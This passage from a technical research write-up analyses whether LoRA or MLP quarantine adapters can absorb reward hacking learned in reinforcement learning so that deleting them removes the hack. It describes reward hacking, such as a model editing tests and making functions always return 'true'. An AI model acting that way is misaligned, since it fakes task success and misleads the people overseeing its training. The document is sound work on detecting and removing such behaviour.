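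The part of the hack left in the shared adapter can also affect honest answers. In the analysis by Rottman and colleagues, a first step on $x$ changes an adapter's output on another input $x'$ in proportion to the dot product of $A_i x$ and $A_i x'$. For an honest input $x' = (1,0,0,0)$, the dot product is 0.6 for the shared adapter and zero for the quarantine. The missed hack has therefore changed the model's behaviour on the honest input through the shared adapter alone, so deleting the quarantine reverses none of that change.

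#### Random subspaces

Adapters usually start with random input directions instead of chosen coordinates. Two random rank-32 subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. On average, a direction in one has only 1/128 of its squared length in the other. Yet the two adapters divide most updates fairly evenly, because an input tends to have about as much of its length in one subspace as in the other. For a single matrix, the quarantine adapter's share of an update averages 50%, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. These differences mostly cancel out over the hundreds of matrices in a language model.

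Making two adapters perpendicular therefore does little by itself to separate behaviours, which may partly explain why O-LoRA did poorly in Azarbal and colleagues' experiments. The subspaces have to match a real difference between hacks and honest work.

### How the shares change during training

Absorption works only if the quarantine's share grows as it learns from flagged hacks. In the earlier toy model, where each adapter was a product $ab$ that grew in proportion to $a^2+b^2$, the quarantine had a 64-to-1 advantage.

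With LoRA's initialization, the two adapters split updates more evenly. Suppose both start with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and flagged hacks raise $b_Q$ to 0.1. The same updates raise $a_Q$ to about 1.005. Now $a^2+b^2$ is 1.02 for the quarantine adapter and 1 for the shared adapter, so the quarantine adapter receives only 50.5% of the next missed hack's update. If $b_Q$ reached 1, its share would be 75%.

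Reinforcement learning may not change the adapters enough for that. Zhang and colleagues show that, at small learning rates, the change in $A$ over a fixed number of steps is proportional to the square of the learning rate. In their experiments, when $A$ began in a chosen subspace, it stayed close to that subspace throughout training. The starting values could therefore determine most of the division between the adapters for an entire run.

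Small changes in $A$ can still weaken a deliberate separation. Once $B_S$ and $B_Q$ are nonzero, a step on $x$ adds a multiple of $x$ to the rows of both $A$ matrices. For example, adding $0.1x$ to the rows $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,0)$ gives $(1.06, 0, 0.08, 0)$ and $(0.06, 0, 1.08, 0)$, so each adapter now responds slightly to the other's coordinates.

A developer could prevent this by freezing both $A$ matrices and training only $B_S$ and $B_Q$. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 12 kinds of adapter in reinforcement learning on maths problems. LoRA with a frozen $A$ averaged 43.0%, about the same as ordinary LoRA's 42.5%. But freezing $A$ also keeps the shares constant. In the four-coordinate example, the shared adapter would receive 36% of every missed hack with that input, however much the quarantine had learned.

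### Separate hidden neurons

An MLP adapter computes its own hidden values, $h_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x$, before multiplying them by $W_{\text{down}}$. GRAFT initialises $W_{\text{down}}$ to zero, so the first step changes the adapter's output by $-\eta\,\delta\,\lVert h_i\rVert^2$. This is the LoRA formula with $h_i$ in place of $A_i x$. Two randomly initialised MLP adapters therefore also split each update roughly equally at first, and any advantage over LoRA must come from what their neurons learn later.

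One possible advantage is that a neuron can respond to a combination of features. Suppose the first coordinate indicates that the model is editing a test, and the second that it is writing a function that always returns "true". Either can be innocent by itself, but together they indicate a hack. A neuron whose gate uses the first coordinate and whose up-projection uses the second has these hidden values:

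| Input | Neuron | One LoRA component with weights $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a test, $(1,0)$ | 0 | $a$ |
| Always returning "true", $(0,1)$ | 0 | $b$ |
| Both, $(1,1)$ | 0.73 | $a+b$ |

The neuron is active only for the hack. A LoRA component that is zero for both innocent inputs must have $a = b = 0$, so it is zero for the hack too. If the quarantine contains such a neuron, innocent rollouts leave that neuron's output weights alone, while missed hacks strengthen them. (The advantage disappears if an earlier layer already represents the combination as a single direction, because LoRA could then use that direction.)

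Deleting an adapter is also cleaner when it has its own neurons. The outputs of two MLP adapters add up after the nonlinear step, so removing one leaves the other's output on the same input unchanged. Two LoRA adapters on a model's gate matrix add up before that step. If the frozen matrix gives −2 for some neuron and each adapter adds 2, the total is 2, and SiLU turns it into 1.76. Without the quarantine adapter, the total is 0, and SiLU gives 0. The two adapters together raised the neuron's gate value from −0.24 to 1.76. The shared adapter alone raises it only to 0, which is 12% of that increase, though it supplied half of the added input. Deleting the quarantine adapter could therefore remove legitimate skills as well as hacks.

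These differences make Ward and colleagues' result plausible, but nobody has shown which of them matters. A controlled comparison would match the adapters' size and location. In Qwen3-8B, whose MLPs are 12,288 neurons wide, rank-16 LoRA adapters on all three matrices of an MLP have exactly as many parameters as one of GRAFT's 64-neuron adapters. The comparison would use the same monitor for both adapter types and measure hack rates and task scores after ablation.

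### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

If random subspaces don't separate the adapters, a developer might choose subspaces based on the structure of the pretrained matrix, such as those spanned by its singular vectors, which are perpendicular and easy to compute. Whether they would help depends partly on where reinforcement learning changes the weights.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. It marked the entries of each matrix that contribute most to its largest singular components. Reinforcement learning changed those entries less often than chance would predict, and it barely rotated the main singular directions. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. The pattern also held in models trained for web research and other multi-step tasks.

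The changes also fell in similar places across runs. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, the sets of changed entries had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.43 by chance. When they scrambled the internal coordinates of particular layers in another model, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. The pretrained structure therefore seems to determine much of where the changes occur.

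Rounding exaggerates the pattern. The models store weights in a 16-bit format, so a tiny update can change a small weight but leave a large one unchanged. But rounding would not explain why the main directions stay nearly fixed. Zhu and colleagues also tried training only some of the weights. Training only those that contribute most to the main directions worked worst, while training the remaining weights and the small ones closely tracked ordinary training.

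#### Adapters that start from singular vectors

MiLoRA resembles PiSSA, but starts an adapter from a matrix's smallest singular components instead of its largest. Both can improve on LoRA in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, they did much worse:

| Starting values | Yin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random (LoRA) | 42.5% | 62.4% |
| Largest components (PiSSA) | 0.2% | 4.6% |
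| Smallest components (MiLoRA) | 18.0% | 51.7% |
| Largest input directions, unscaled, $B=0$ | Not tested | 65.0% |
| Smallest input directions, unscaled, $B=0$ | Not tested | 63.8% |

The columns use different sets of problems, so scores can only be compared within a column. The model scored 40.5% on Yin and colleagues' problems before training, so PiSSA destroyed nearly all of its existing ability.

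Yin and colleagues attribute PiSSA's failure to a conflict between its directions and those that reinforcement learning favours. MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest singular values instead of the largest, also fails. They think its starting values are too close to zero to keep the updates in the directions it starts with. Zhang and colleagues dispute this because they measured MiLoRA's first update and found that it was not negligible.

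Zhang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the scaling of the starting values is a separate cause. The approximate formula for an adapter's change contains $A^\top A$ and $BB^\top$, and PiSSA scales both $A$ and $B$ by the square roots of the singular values. A direction with a singular value of 10 therefore learns ten times as fast as it would without the scaling. When they removed the scaling but kept the same directions, PiSSA collapsed later and less severely, and MiLoRA's instability almost disappeared.

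The best result in the table comes from using the largest input directions without scaling, with $B$ initialized to zero and a learning rate that falls during training. These directions are therefore usable in reinforcement learning, although training in them is more fragile.

### A quarantine defined by singular vectors

None of these experiments included a deliberate loophole, so applying their results to a quarantine is an inference. They suggest that two adapters that start in different subspaces would mostly stay in them. But hacks and honest skills might not divide between those subspaces, because singular vectors describe what a pretrained matrix already does, and reward hacking may not correspond to any particular group of them.

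If the quarantine gets the largest directions, there is little reason to expect the hack to concentrate there, because ordinary reinforcement learning makes few changes in those directions. PiSSA's scaling would increase the quarantine's share of each update, but for honest rollouts as well as missed hacks. Deleting the quarantine would then remove more of the skill along with more of the hack. The scaling could also make the whole run collapse.

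The smallest directions are probably closer to where reinforcement learning makes its changes, but honest learning happens there too. If runs on different tasks change many of the same weights, a hack and an honest solution to the same puzzle probably do as well. (This is suggestive at best, because two updates can change the same weights in different directions.)

The signed initialisation in *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* is a partial exception because it also uses activations on cheating and clean answers. But it builds on PiSSA-style starting values, and its 30-step runs, at a learning rate of 0.00007, may have been too short to reveal a collapse. Zhu and colleagues tested PiSSA for 200 steps at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001, and it often collapsed early at the higher rates. A collapsed model could no longer write a working hack, so its hack rate would also be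 low. A longer test would therefore have to count honest solutions too.

A developer could check a proposed basis before building a quarantine from it. The developer would train two copies of the same model, one with the loophole and one without, and measure what fraction of each copy's weight change lies in the quarantine directions. If the fractions are about the same, the basis does not distinguish learning to hack from learning the task.
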